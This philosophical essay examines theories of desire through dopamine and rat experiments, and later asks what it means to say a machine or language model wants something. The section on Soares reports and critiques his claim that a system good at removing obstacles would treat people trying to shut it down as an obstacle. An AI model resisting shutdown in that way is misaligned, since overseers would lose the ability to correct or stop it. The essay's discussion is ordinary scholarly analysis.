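On Pober's theory, to want *p* is for one's reward system to expect *p* to be rewarding. More exactly, it is for the system to respond to signs of *p*, as the monkeys' brains came to respond to the light. The expectation must be the reward system's own and not just a belief. Homer's watering mouth is a symptom of such an expectation. If he had merely calculated that he would probably enjoy the bar, that wouldn't have counted as wanting it.

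Pober's main argument is that desires cause us to try to get things before we have them, so an occurrent desire must be activity in the part of the system that predicts rewards. A response to receiving the juice comes too late to make the monkey press the lever, whereas the expectation that the light sets off comes in time. Pober thinks of a standing desire as a light bulb and an occurrent desire as the same bulb lit up. If so, the standing desire must also belong to the predicting part.

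The argument shows that expectations prompt our actions, but Schroeder can dispute the comparison with the bulb. In the worked example, the light came to carry an expectation of 1 only because the juice was worth 1 to the monkey. If the juice had been worth nothing, the light would have carried no expectation and the monkey wouldn't have pressed. Schroeder could say that the monkey's standing desire is whatever makes the juice worth 1, and that this desire causes action through the expectations it creates. As Haas notes, expected value differs from reward: grinding coffee beans has a high expected value because it leads to coffee, though grinding itself isn't rewarding. Pober doesn't want to say that we desire the grinding for its own sake, so he says that the signs must be signs of something directly rewarding. But Homer's Milky Way is no longer rewarding when he eats it. Pober presumably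 means that it was rewarding when Homer's brain learned what the wrapper meant, in which case past rewards still determine what our desires are for.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions and rejected it, because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies, drawing on the philosopher Bence Nanay, that direction of fit concerns what we should do with a state, not what it represents. Believing that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wanting it to be sunny there represent the same thing. So a desire could have the content of a prediction as long as we don't treat it as we treat a belief. This reply seems fair, but Pober still needs to say why the reward system's expectation is something to act on and not just something to correct, since the system does correct it every time a reward fails to come. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx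 goes further and treats even reward signals as information about what is of basic value to a creature, which leaves open that the signals could mislead it.

The drawback of Pober's revision is what it implies about addiction. In the worked example, the error shrinks as the expectation grows, so the monkey's expectation never goes above 1. Addictive drugs act on dopamine directly. Suppose that a drug produces a signal of at least 0.5 whatever the person expected. Her expectation would then rise by at least 0.25 with each dose, without limit, and she would feel a pull towards the drug out of all proportion to what it gave her. Arpaly and Schroeder use this to explain why we partly excuse addicts. We blame a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but probably not quite as much as one who does it to watch a football match. They say that we should judge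 the addict by her intrinsic desire for the drug, which is weaker than her behaviour suggests because her inflated expectations add a force that isn't part of the desire.

If expectations are desires, as Pober thinks, this excuse disappears, and the addict just wants the drug very much. Pober accepts this and says there may be other reasons to excuse her. The Notre Dame reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* had already doubted the excuse for the simpler reason that a craving is just what a strong desire feels like when we don't satisfy it. But addicts on their way to buy a drug sometimes say they no longer even want it. If Pober is right, they are mistaken about themselves, whereas on the original theory what they say could be close to the truth.

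## Experiments that separated wanting, liking and learning, and the case for more than one kind of desire

An addict who says, on her way to buy a drug, that she no longer wants it may be describing something real, even if she sounds confused. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have altered the brains and bodies of animals so that they eat what seems to disgust them or ignore food they seem to enjoy. These are real cases that resemble the imagined radio man and Weather Watchers. Animals cannot tell us what they want, though, so our conclusions depend heavily on which behaviours we take as signs of wanting and which as signs of liking.

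### What dopamine cells respond to

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews the recordings that made the reward prediction error famous in neuroscience. As a monkey learned that a light meant juice, the burst of firing in its dopamine cells moved from the juice to the light. If no juice came, the cells fired less than they do at rest, exactly when it was due. That was more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to mark the time, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of it.

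Each of these responses appeared in 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine cells. A piece of apple had the same effect as juice, while a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not. A computer model that learned from prediction errors produced the same pattern during its training.

This helps the reward theory, which needs a signal that many different rewards can trigger and that could teach the animal something. But recording a cell shows what it responds to, not what its response causes. The burst moved to the light over the same days that the monkey began to reach for a lever as soon as the light came on, so perhaps the burst causes the reaching. Schultz and colleagues propose that the signal both teaches and influences choices. A motivational theorist can say that only the influence on choices has anything to do with wanting.

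Some critics of the prediction-error account dispute more than where in the brain the calculation happens, which Pober thought was their only disagreement with it. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), propose that animals learn by looking back from an important event to whatever came before it. They found that dopamine release in mice fitted this account and did not fit prediction errors. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), argue that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from what it does, and that the error signal must come from somewhere else. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, a study of rats tested both hungry and full, offers a milder revision, attributing dopamine release partly to a running record of past rewards and partly to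 the animal's knowledge of what leads to what.

If Coddington and colleagues are right, a larger burst means faster learning but doesn't determine whether the learning strengthens a habit or weakens it. Schroeder uses that difference to distinguish desires from aversions, so he would have to find something other than burst size to explain it. Jeong's account is a bigger problem for him, because an event can be important to an animal by being dreadful, and in that case activating the system would not be a sign of wanting. A reward theorist can reply that to want something is to have its representation drive *whatever* does the strengthening, and that finding the mechanism is a job for neuroscience. This saves the definition, but Schroeder's case for it was that one system teaches the animal and also causes its actions and pleasures. If the dopamine system causes actions without carrying the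 reward signal, his argument from natural kinds would favour the motivational theory.

### Rats that liked sugar and would not eat

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure, and Morillo built her theory of desire on that idea. Roy Wise had proposed that blocking an animal's dopamine receptors takes away all of life's pleasures, though he later withdrew the claim. A study by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson provided evidence against it.

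Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres, and gave ten others the same injection without the toxin. Rats that have lost their dopamine will starve even when food is within reach, so the researchers fed the injured rats by tube. They analysed only the 12 that never ate on their own during the tests. They later examined the brains and found that eight of these rats had lost over 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a region involved in movement and habit. Three had lost over 99 per cent both there and in the nucleus accumbens, the region scientists most often connect with reward.

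To measure pleasure without relying on the rats' appetite, the researchers ran a little liquid into each rat's mouth and filmed its face. Normal rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and rub their chins when they taste bitter quinine. The rats without dopamine did the same. They made as many pleased movements as normal rats, and more for stronger sugar. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes normal rats seem to enjoy sugar more, had the same effect on the rats without dopamine.

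These movements might be reflexes, since a rat whose forebrain has been cut off from its brainstem still licks at sugar. But such a rat can't learn to dislike a taste that is followed by illness. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave eight of the rats without dopamine a new sweet mixture three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. Like seven normal rats, they switched from licking to gaping. Their reactions therefore seem to reflect how their forebrains evaluated the taste, though this doesn't settle whether the rats consciously felt anything, which Strawson would want to know.

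Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals need dopamine for "wanting" but not for "liking". They use quotation marks because their meanings are more specific than the ordinary ones. To "want" something in their sense is to give it incentive salience, a quality that makes its sight or smell catch the animal's attention and draw the animal towards it. Sugar in the mouth still pleased the rats, but the sight of food no longer drew them. The reverse happened in an earlier experiment, in which Berridge and Elliot Valenstein ran a current through rats' lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain where stimulation activates dopamine pathways among others. The rats ate avidly while the current was on but showed no increase in pleasure, and if anything more disgust. In monkeys, according to *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the effects of dopaminergic transmission*, drugs that block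 dopamine made two animals less willing to work for a reward but did not change how much they drank or how strongly they preferred sugar water.

A hedonic theorist can give up Morillo's claim about dopamine and keep her theory of desire. But the rats are also a problem for the simple hedonic definition, which implies that they want sugar because they are disposed to enjoy it when they get it, even though they do nothing to get any. Smithies's theory handles the rats better, because it says a rat wants sugar only if it enjoys *imagining* sugar. Nobody has measured whether these rats do, and losing dopamine may have removed that pleasure but not the pleasure of tasting sugar. But on this theory the rats' pleased faces are no evidence of desire, and pleasure in imagining is much harder to observe in a rat.

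The motivational theory implies that the rats without dopamine don't want food and the stimulated rats do, which is the natural verdict on both experiments. The rats without dopamine can walk, chew and groom themselves but don't use these movements to eat, so they differ from a paralysed Nora, who may still want tea. The stimulated rats are a harder case for the theory, since Smithies can class them with the radio man.

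The experiments give the reward theory mixed support. The rats had lost nearly all the cells that deliver the reward signal, so the theory implies that they wanted almost nothing, which fits their refusal to eat. Yet they still learned to dislike the sweet mixture. Schroeder can answer that this was learning from punishment, which he and Arpaly attribute to a separate system. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that their experiments don't settle whether an animal without dopamine can learn a new liking.

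*Dopamine in the Brain* describes a later experiment on mice engineered to make no dopamine. Researchers gave the mice caffeine, which got them moving without dopamine, and let them explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. On a later day, once a drug had restored their dopamine, the mice knew where to go. They had therefore learned where the reward was without the signal that Schroeder takes to be central to desire. A reward theorist can reply that the caffeine set off another signal that did the same job, and that may be right. But Arpaly and Schroeder had argued that no second system had been found, and the theory is harder to test if theorists can add one whenever an experiment requires it.

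Incentive salience also makes sense of addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Berridge and Terry Robinson recall that they too once believed that dopamine was pleasure. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drugs more and more and be able to take less. Nobody thinks addiction is like that. On their theory, the drug and everything associated with it become more strongly "wanted" while the pleasure stays the same or fades. This brings back, in another form, the excuse that Arpaly and Schroeder offered to addicts and that Pober gave up, because part of what moves the addict is a pull that she may neither enjoy nor endorse. Matthen, whose account of desire is discussed below, doubts that such a pull is a desire in the full sense, since she may be unable to offer it as a reason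 for taking the drug.

### The salt lever

In the experiments described so far, dopamine drives "wanting" without pleasure. Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge tested whether it can also do so without previous learning. Their 2013 paper, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used 12 rats and three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall, a pulse of water as salty as the Dead Sea went straight into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever, ignored the third, and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

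One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe salt shortage, which none of them had experienced before. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever and the lever that predicted nothing did not increase. Until this test was over, the rats had found that much salt disgusting every time they tasted it. When their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

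Elephants in Kenya behave similarly, according to a report cited in the paper. After finding salty rocks in a volcanic cave once, they follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain.

If a cue's power to attract came only from what had followed it in the past, the rats should have needed several tastes of salt in their new state before they warmed to the lever. Robinson and Berridge instead use a formula that combines what the animal has learned with the present state of its brain:

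*present pull of the cue = (r + log κ) + γ × value expected next*

Here r is the value that the animal learned, κ (kappa) represents its brain state, and γ makes later rewards count for less, as in the prediction error. While the rat is in the state in which it learned, κ is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and the rat expects nothing further. If the salt shortage raises κ to 1,000, whose logarithm to base 10 is 3, the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches. Multiplying −2 by 1,000 would have made the lever more repulsive.

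But the formula alone doesn't explain why κ raised the value of the salt lever and not the sugar lever. Robinson and Berridge propose that the lever calls up a memory of the salty taste, which the brain then values according to what the body needs now rather than how much the rat liked it before.

The original reward theory copes with this fairly well. Once the rat is short of salt, the taste of salt would act as a reward, so on this theory the rat wanted salt from that night on. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds this dependence on the body into an ordinary learning model by adding a quantity that measures how far the body is from its normal state. Pober's revised theory has more trouble. He says that wanting is the reward system's expectation of reward, and his case of Homer and the Milky Way makes sense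 if expectations come from rewards an animal has had, but the rats had never been rewarded by that much salt. He can keep the theory if he allows the system to work out a new expectation on the spot, but then reward-based learning explains much less about what we want.

Besides approaching the lever, over four fifths of the rats showed signs of pleasure, licking as if they tasted something good, towards the end of the time that the lever was out. A hedonic theorist can take this as evidence that they enjoyed the thought of salt and approached the lever for that reason. So the experiment separates wanting from past reward but not from liking, since wanting and liking changed together. Robinson and Berridge note that the rats had already learned to treat one lever as attractive, which may have made it easier for them to be drawn to another.

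The paper's running title is "'Wanting' What You Know Is Bad". Rats probably have no beliefs about what is bad, but if a person reacted like this, her desire would conflict with all her evidence about the thing she wanted. That counts against the view that to want something is to believe it good. Stampe can accept this result, because he can say that the lever came to seem good before the rat had any grounds for thinking it was.

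### Hunger that an animal has to learn about

Animals do not always adjust so quickly. In a 1992 experiment, Bernard Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. He then made them hungry and gave them the lever again, but with no food, so that they couldn't learn anything new from eating it. Only rats that had previously eaten the food while hungry pressed more than before. Likewise, a rat that has learned to press while hungry keeps pressing after a full meal, unless it has previously eaten the food on a full stomach.

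Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, repeated the experiment with thirst. They kept rats short of water on alternate days. Half the rats tasted a flavoured drink only on days when they were thirsty, and half only on days when they were not. They then trained all the rats to press a lever for the drink, with plenty of water available. They excluded four rats that failed to learn, which left four groups of seven. In the 20-minute test, which again gave no drink, thirsty rats pressed more than the others only if they had tasted the drink while thirsty. When the lever began to work again, all the thirsty rats soon pressed at a high rate. The drink was evidently just as good for the rats that had held back, but they had not yet learned how good it was when they were thirsty.

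Balleine and his colleague Anthony Dickinson call this process incentive learning. In their view, quoted in the lecture slides *An Interface Problem*, an animal has to learn by eating a food what it is worth when the animal is hungry, because hunger does not directly determine how much the animal values a goal. They describe actions as thereby "liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation".

All this seems to conflict with the salt experiment, where rats that had never been short of salt behaved as if they knew what it would be worth. Robinson and Berridge explain the difference by the kind of behaviour involved. The salt lever was a cue that the rats had learned to associate with a taste, whereas pressing a lever for food is an action that the rat chooses by remembering how good the result was. A blog post, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, suggests that distance also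 matters. It points out that Balleine's own rats behaved in both ways within a single experiment. To get the food, they had to press the lever, then walk over and push open a flap. Rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap, and rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened it often. So hunger acts at once on what an animal does when food is almost in reach, and needs experience to affect what it does a few steps earlier. (The flap may also have smelled of food, but the post reports a later study that found a similar effect of distance.)

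These results are a problem for the simplest picture of how belief and desire produce action. The hungry rats did not at first press more, as they should have if hunger is a desire to eat and they had learned that pressing gets them food. The simple hedonic definition goes wrong in a similar way, because the rats were already disposed to enjoy the food more. Smithies can say that they didn't yet enjoy the *thought* of it more. Pober's theory also handles this result better than the salt result, since the reward system's expectation hadn't yet changed. Schroeder has to say that a hungry rat wants the food more from the start but acts on the desire only when its expectations change.

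Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and argues from incentive learning that the two influence action in different ways. On his view, a drive works indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding, while a desire is a state that the animal acts on. The hungry rat has a drive from the moment it misses a meal, but it acquires a stronger desire for the pellets only after it has tried them while hungry. Butlin counts this sharp distinction as an advantage over Schroeder's theory, which treats hunger as a temporary desire derived from a lasting desire for stable energy levels, located in the hypothalamus.

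In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen defends the older view that hunger is simply a desire to eat, and derives from no other desire. Someone who becomes hungry gains a good reason to eat, even if nothing else about her changes. Hunger also competes with other reasons as desires do. Matthen imagines being hungry when he is due to examine a doctoral student, and putting off lunch without much struggle. Hunger can't just be an unpleasant feeling that we eat to get rid of, because someone who knew she would stay hungry however much she ate would still have the same motive to eat. It can also be pleasant, for example before a holiday feast.

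Against Schroeder, Matthen argues that if a hungry traveller turns down an obscure street by chance and finds something delicious, he is likely to go that way again when hungry. He learns from the eating, not from the recovery of his blood sugar some time later. This seems right, and it strengthens Katz's complaint that Schroeder's theory misdescribes a child reaching for a roll. Matthen says his disagreement with Butlin is ultimately about what makes one desire derive from another. Matthen thinks only reasoning does this, and people don't become hungry by reasoning.

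But that reply doesn't explain why the hungry rat presses no harder. Matthen could say that the rat wants to eat but doesn't appreciate how well *this* food would serve. Balleine's rats had eaten the new food only when they were not hungry. Similarly, a person who has only ever had a certain soup after a large lunch may not think of it when she is starving. But this answer concedes to Butlin that hunger alone doesn't make an animal value a particular food more highly. The rats' behavior at the flap suggests a compromise. Matthen's best example is his dog, who eats what is put in the bowl without knowing that it will do him any good, and near the bowl hunger does work as a desire to eat. Butlin seems right about what the dog would do farther away, in a place where he had learned to find food when he was full.

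### One word for several states

Some philosophers conclude that "desire" names more than one state. Wayne Davis argued in *The Two Senses of Desire* (1986) that the ordinary word is ambiguous between what he called volitive and appetitive desire. Volitive desire goes with intending to do something, and appetitive desire is what we have when we crave something, long for it or look forward to it. The father who drives to the school meeting has a volitive desire to go but no appetitive one. Someone on a diet may have an appetitive desire for cake but intend not to eat it. On this view, the father is right when he says he doesn't want to go, although a motivational theorist has to claim that he is mistaken about his own mind. He isn't a counterexample to Hume either, since he has a volitive desire to go.

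In 2019, Heathwood made a similar distinction between merely being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. He applied it to well-being. Many philosophers hold that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. If that were true of everything we are disposed to get, the father's life would go better the longer the meeting lasted as planned. Heathwood says that only what we are genuinely attracted to counts, so the radio man gains nothing when another radio comes on.

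Davis relied on how people talk, but it is hard to tell whether "He wants to go but he doesn't want to" reveals two senses of "want" or expresses two conflicting desires of the same kind. Carruthers (2025) bases a similar division on psychology in *Pleasure and (Affective Forms of) Desire*, and says that the ordinary notion of desire covers two very different kinds of state. Some are goals and intentions, and others are emotion-like or "affective" desires. When someone considers doing something, she pictures it, and the parts of her brain that evaluate outcomes respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the picture. The result is an affective desire. If it wins out over its rivals, she forms an intention, which then guides her without having to feel like anything. Carruthers thinks philosophers who treat desire as a disposition to act have usually described the goal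 and overlooked the feeling that led to it.

The three divisions don't quite match the one that Berridge found in rats. A rat that eats avidly while gaping in disgust is hardly pursuing a goal it has decided on, and it apparently doesn't feel Carruthers's anticipatory pleasure either. Carruthers can partly account for this, because he thinks that affective desires also contain an automatic urge to move, which takes effort to hold back. In the stimulated rats, the urge might occur without the pleasure. But if the urge and the pleasure can occur separately, and each can move the animal, we can choose whether to call them parts of one state or two states that usually occur together.

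If the division is right, several standard counterexamples lose their force. The radio man example refutes the motivational theory as an account of appetitive desire but not as an account of volitive desire. The Weather Watchers are the reverse case, since they are attracted to sunshine without having any goal. Each theory would then be a reasonable account of something people call wanting, but mistaken in claiming to cover the rest. The addict could truthfully say that she doesn't want the drug and still be on her way to buy it because she "wants" it in Berridge's sense.

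A defender of a single theory need not accept this. People with certain brain injuries forget new events within minutes but still get better at a new skill with practice. Psychologists concluded that there are different kinds of memory, yet nobody thinks this makes "memory" a misleading word like "jade", because in every kind past experience affects what a person can do now. Perhaps something also unites the kinds of desire. Schroeder thinks that the same intrinsic desires produce both goals and feelings of attraction, so on his theory the father's goal of attending the meeting comes from a desire to do his duty. The salt-starved rat fits this theory well, as its behaviour and its signs of pleasure changed together and from a single cause, but the rats without dopamine fit it badly, because they still showed pleasure after losing the system that was supposed to produce it.

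A holistic theorist can count all these states as contributing to a single desire, and say that the stimulated rat partly wants its food. This is hard to refute, but experimenters can already predict which part of the rat's behaviour will survive a drug, a meal or an injury, and a theory that only adds up the signs of desire cannot. Theorists who distinguish several kinds of desire have this advantage, but they still have to explain why people outside the laboratory so often pursue and enjoy the same things. Carruthers can explain this because, on his account, most goals begin as pleasant thoughts, while Davis doesn't need to because he was analysing a word.

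## What people have meant by saying that a machine wants something, 1971 to 2026

If "desire" covers several states even in people and rats, someone who says that a machine wants something could mean any of them. Philosophers and engineers have talked this way about machines for more than fifty years, and they have nearly always meant what the machine does or is likely to do rather than what it feels.

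### A chess computer and a thermostat

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the electrical events inside the computer until it printed the move, which Dennett says would work in principle but would be pointless labour. She could take the design stance and work out from the program what the computer will do if nothing breaks, but he says the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer knows where the pieces are and has the goal of checkmate, and working out the most rational move.

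Dennett says that once we predict a chess computer's moves by assuming it has information and goals, it is "a small step" to calling the information its beliefs and the goals its desires. The step is small because he claims only that crediting the computer with desires lets us predict it, not that it really has them. We would make the same predictions if we spoke of "goal-specifications" instead. A player can refuse to use this method, but will then lose to the computer.

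As in Stalnaker's definition, we have to credit the computer with beliefs and desires together, and each limits what the other can be. Dennett accepts this circularity. If we found strange creatures on another planet, he says, we would work out what they needed to survive, assume that natural selection had made them fairly good at getting it, and attribute beliefs and desires to them on that basis. A chess computer has no such needs, so we start from the rules of chess and what its makers were trying to build. Unlike Stalnaker, who was explaining what a desire is, Dennett in 1971 was explaining when it is useful to talk as if there were one.

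The difference shows up if we ask whether the computer wants to win. On the motivational theory, it does if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will lead to its winning. It can respond to every legal move. But if its opponent tips over the board or pulls out the plug, it does nothing to stop her, and it would be odd to say that it was disposed to stop her but something prevented it. At most, it wants checkmate in the game that it represents. We can predict its moves very well without deciding whether that counts as wanting to win.

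*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), says that it can be right to say a machine has wants if the words give the same information about the machine as they would about a person, and useful if they help us understand, predict or repair it. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, McCarthy wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was. In fact, a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck.

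McCarthy credits a simple thermostat with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with one goal, that the room should be OK. He admits that we understand a single thermostat perfectly well without this description, but it fits all thermostats, however they measure temperature. He also says it is hard to think of any goals to give a car, even though a car is more complex than a thermostat.

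McCarthy treats a goal as a belief of the form "It would be good if ...". Read literally, this is the theory that Lewis attacked nine years later. But McCarthy uses a motivational test to judge whether we have found the right goals, which is whether the machine does what it believes will achieve them. He adds that a thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to describe its belief belongs to our language. Presumably it need not understand "good" either. If so, "good" is only part of how we write the goal down, and if a thermostat wants anything, it does so only in the motivational sense.

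McCarthy does not want to define wants by behaviour alone, since one state of mind can keep another from showing, as when someone thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. He instead sets conditions for judging together everything we ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly as information comes in, the machine's behaviour should make sense as an attempt to reach its goals, and we should ascribe no more than we need, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. He compares the task to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is the only one, yet people almost never find two. The comparison seems right for thermostats, which can want very little. Interpreting Nora's choice between two covered cups is more like solving a very short cryptogram, which McCarthy allows can have several solutions.

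### Desires as entries in a program

Programmers can also put desires into a machine explicitly. Belief-desire-intention software stores a description of its surroundings (its "beliefs"), a set of goals (its "desires") and a record of what it is currently committed to doing (its "intentions"). Tim Miller, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), points out that we can describe many older planning programs in the same terms, even if their programmers never used them. The goal is the desire, and the steps towards it are the intentions.

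Suppose a delivery robot's list of desires contains "parcel in room 12" and "battery charged by six". It picks the parcel goal, plans a route, finds a door shut and plans another route without dropping the goal. The entry "parcel in room 12" then does much of what the motivational theory requires of a desire, because of how the rest of the program uses it. If the programmer had named the list "list A", the robot would still deliver the parcel. If no other part of the program read the list, calling it "desires" would not make the robot want anything.

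A built-in list can also disagree with what we would conclude from watching the machine. McCarthy says that he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if his conditions approved a quite different set of beliefs from the sentences a programmer had stored in the machine, but he doesn't say which set he would then give up. The same could happen with goals. Suppose a robot has "parcel in room 12" on its list but, because of a mistake in the code, takes every parcel to room 21, steering around any obstacles. Someone following the list would say that it wants to get the parcel to room 12 and keeps failing. A motivational theorist would have to ask whether it moves the parcel when it has information that this is the wrong room, and if it does, the list was right.

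### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

A language model has no list of goals that a programmer can open and read, so people went back to judging what a machine wants by watching what it does. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) in response to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when those who had expected AI agents would change their minds. He replied that the models' lack of wants and their weakness, at the time, at long and novel projects were more or less the same fact.

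Soares says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine, or whether it resembles what a person feels.

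He argues that long projects in the real world keep producing surprises that nobody can plan for. A system that finishes such projects must therefore keep noticing what has gone wrong and finding another way to the same target, which from the outside looks like wanting. He adds that the target need not be the one its makers trained it to pursue. Humans, for example, evolved to want food, warmth and admiration because these once led to having more descendants, but they went on to invent birth control, which lets them have fewer.

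Taken literally, Soares's definition covers too much. It implies that a river wants to reach the sea, since it gets there from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and that a person wants to stutter if she does so in all sorts of situations, however hard she tries not to. The blender example shows that Soares has in mind a system that changes its methods but keeps its goal. To change its methods sensibly, though, a system needs information about what would work. That information plays the role of belief in the motivational theory, so the two accounts are closer than the word "behaviorist" suggests.

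It is harder to say what is doing the wanting. A language model will suggest ways around each difficulty we report, whether we ask it how to get a bridge built or how to get it stopped, so the model on its own seems to want neither. If we put it in a program that keeps asking how to get the bridge built and carries out the answers, the whole system fits Soares's definition, but we can reverse what it wants by editing one line of text.

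Soares ends by warning that a system good enough at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. This may be true of some systems, but it doesn't follow from the definition. Soares counts a chess computer's ability to win however its opponent moves as a kind of wanting, but the computer does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it. The warning applies to systems that have targets in the outside world and can represent being switched off as something that would keep them from reaching those targets. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky use "want" in much the same outward sense in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that training a machine to succeed at hard tasks tends to produce one that behaves as though it wants things.

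### Targets and rankings

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung uses "goals", "preferences" and "wants" interchangeably, and applies Dennett's test to all three. A system has a goal if saying so helps us predict, understand or control it. A chess program can qualify, and even a bacterium does, because it reliably avoids harmful substances. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or restoring, so saying that it has the goal of calculating correctly would tell us nothing new.

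Dung adds a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, in which a system separately represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to choose. Balleine and Dickinson drew a similar distinction in rats between pressing a lever out of habit and pressing it for the food. Dung also says that it is sometimes useful to treat a system that learns from rewards as having the goal of maximising reward. This is an ordinary motivational claim. It differs from Schroeder's reward theory, on which a monkey whose brain treats juice as a reward wants the juice, not the signal that the juice sets off.

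List defines a desire as a representation of a target state to be achieved, or else as a ranking of such states or an assignment of utilities to them. Both definitions are common in philosophy and computer science, but something can fit one without fitting the other. A thermostat has a target but, at best, a trivial ranking. The widower can rank his wife's having lived above his having learned the piano, though he can't bring about either. Representing a state also isn't enough to make it a target. A drawing of a finished house represents a state that somebody might aim at, but that state becomes a target only when a builder works from the drawing.

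List's version of this last point is that an agent's states must control what it does. A mental state controls an action if the person would also have acted in similar circumstances with that state, and would not have acted without it. Someone's intention to vote yes makes them raise their arm in this sense. List also disagrees with Dennett about the intentional stance. He thinks that if we can explain a machine well by its beliefs and desires, this is evidence that it has them, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what having them consists in. So we could be wrong about a machine even after predicting it well, which was hardly possible on Dennett's account in 1971.

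### Asking the models what they prefer

A language model, unlike a thermostat, can state preferences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models say they prefer with what they do. They asked several of Anthropic's models what they would most like to talk about, repeating each of three wordings of the question a hundred times. They then let each model move between four virtual rooms containing letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, those in another contained coding problems, those in a third contained repetitive tasks, and those in the last criticised and belittled the model. In some conditions, they attached costs and rewards to the choices.

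In the version they updated in May 2026, they say there is "no formal definition" of a language model's preference. They look instead for topics that a model keeps saying it is interested in or keeps returning to, and count its preferences as stable if its words and choices correlate. They found such correlations, more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. The models' answers to a separate questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts without altering their meaning.

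The test is motivational, with the model's own statements as a second source of evidence, and Tagliabue and Dung say that it would not satisfy someone with a more demanding idea of preference. But they also want to measure welfare, and they assume that a subject is generally better off when it gets what it prefers. Heathwood would count toward its welfare only getting what it is genuinely attracted to. A model that keeps walking into the room about its favourite topic could be like the radio man. A correlation between its movements and its statements would not rule this out, because a radio man could also say that he would like to turn on some radios.

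A different method gives each outcome a number. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used it in *Utility Engineering* (2025), and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated it. The researchers show a model two outcomes, such as the rescue of 60 giraffes and the rescue of one jellyfish, and make it choose. After thousands of such choices they look for the utilities that best account for them, using a model of choice named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the value of each outcome as wobbling from one occasion to the next around a fixed average *u*, and assumes that the chooser takes whichever outcome is worth more at that moment. If we suppose for simplicity that every value wobbles with a standard deviation of 1, then

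P(chooses *i* over *j*) = Φ((*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For the language model DeepSeek V3.2, Zhou and Ackerman's fit gave 60 humans saved a utility of 3.23, 60 giraffes 2.51 and one jellyfish −2.17. The gap between the humans and the giraffes is 0.72, so on our simplified version the model should choose the humans about 70 per cent of the time. It should choose the giraffes over the jellyfish almost always.

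To check the fit, Zhou and Ackerman held back one pair in twenty and used the utilities to predict the models' answers. Across seven models and four kinds of outcome (people of various religions saved, people of various countries saved, animals saved, and political policies enacted), the predictions were right 94.4 per cent of the time on average. The lowest figure for any model and kind of outcome was 88.9 per cent. The models' choices were therefore very orderly, though partly because the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer of the same group.

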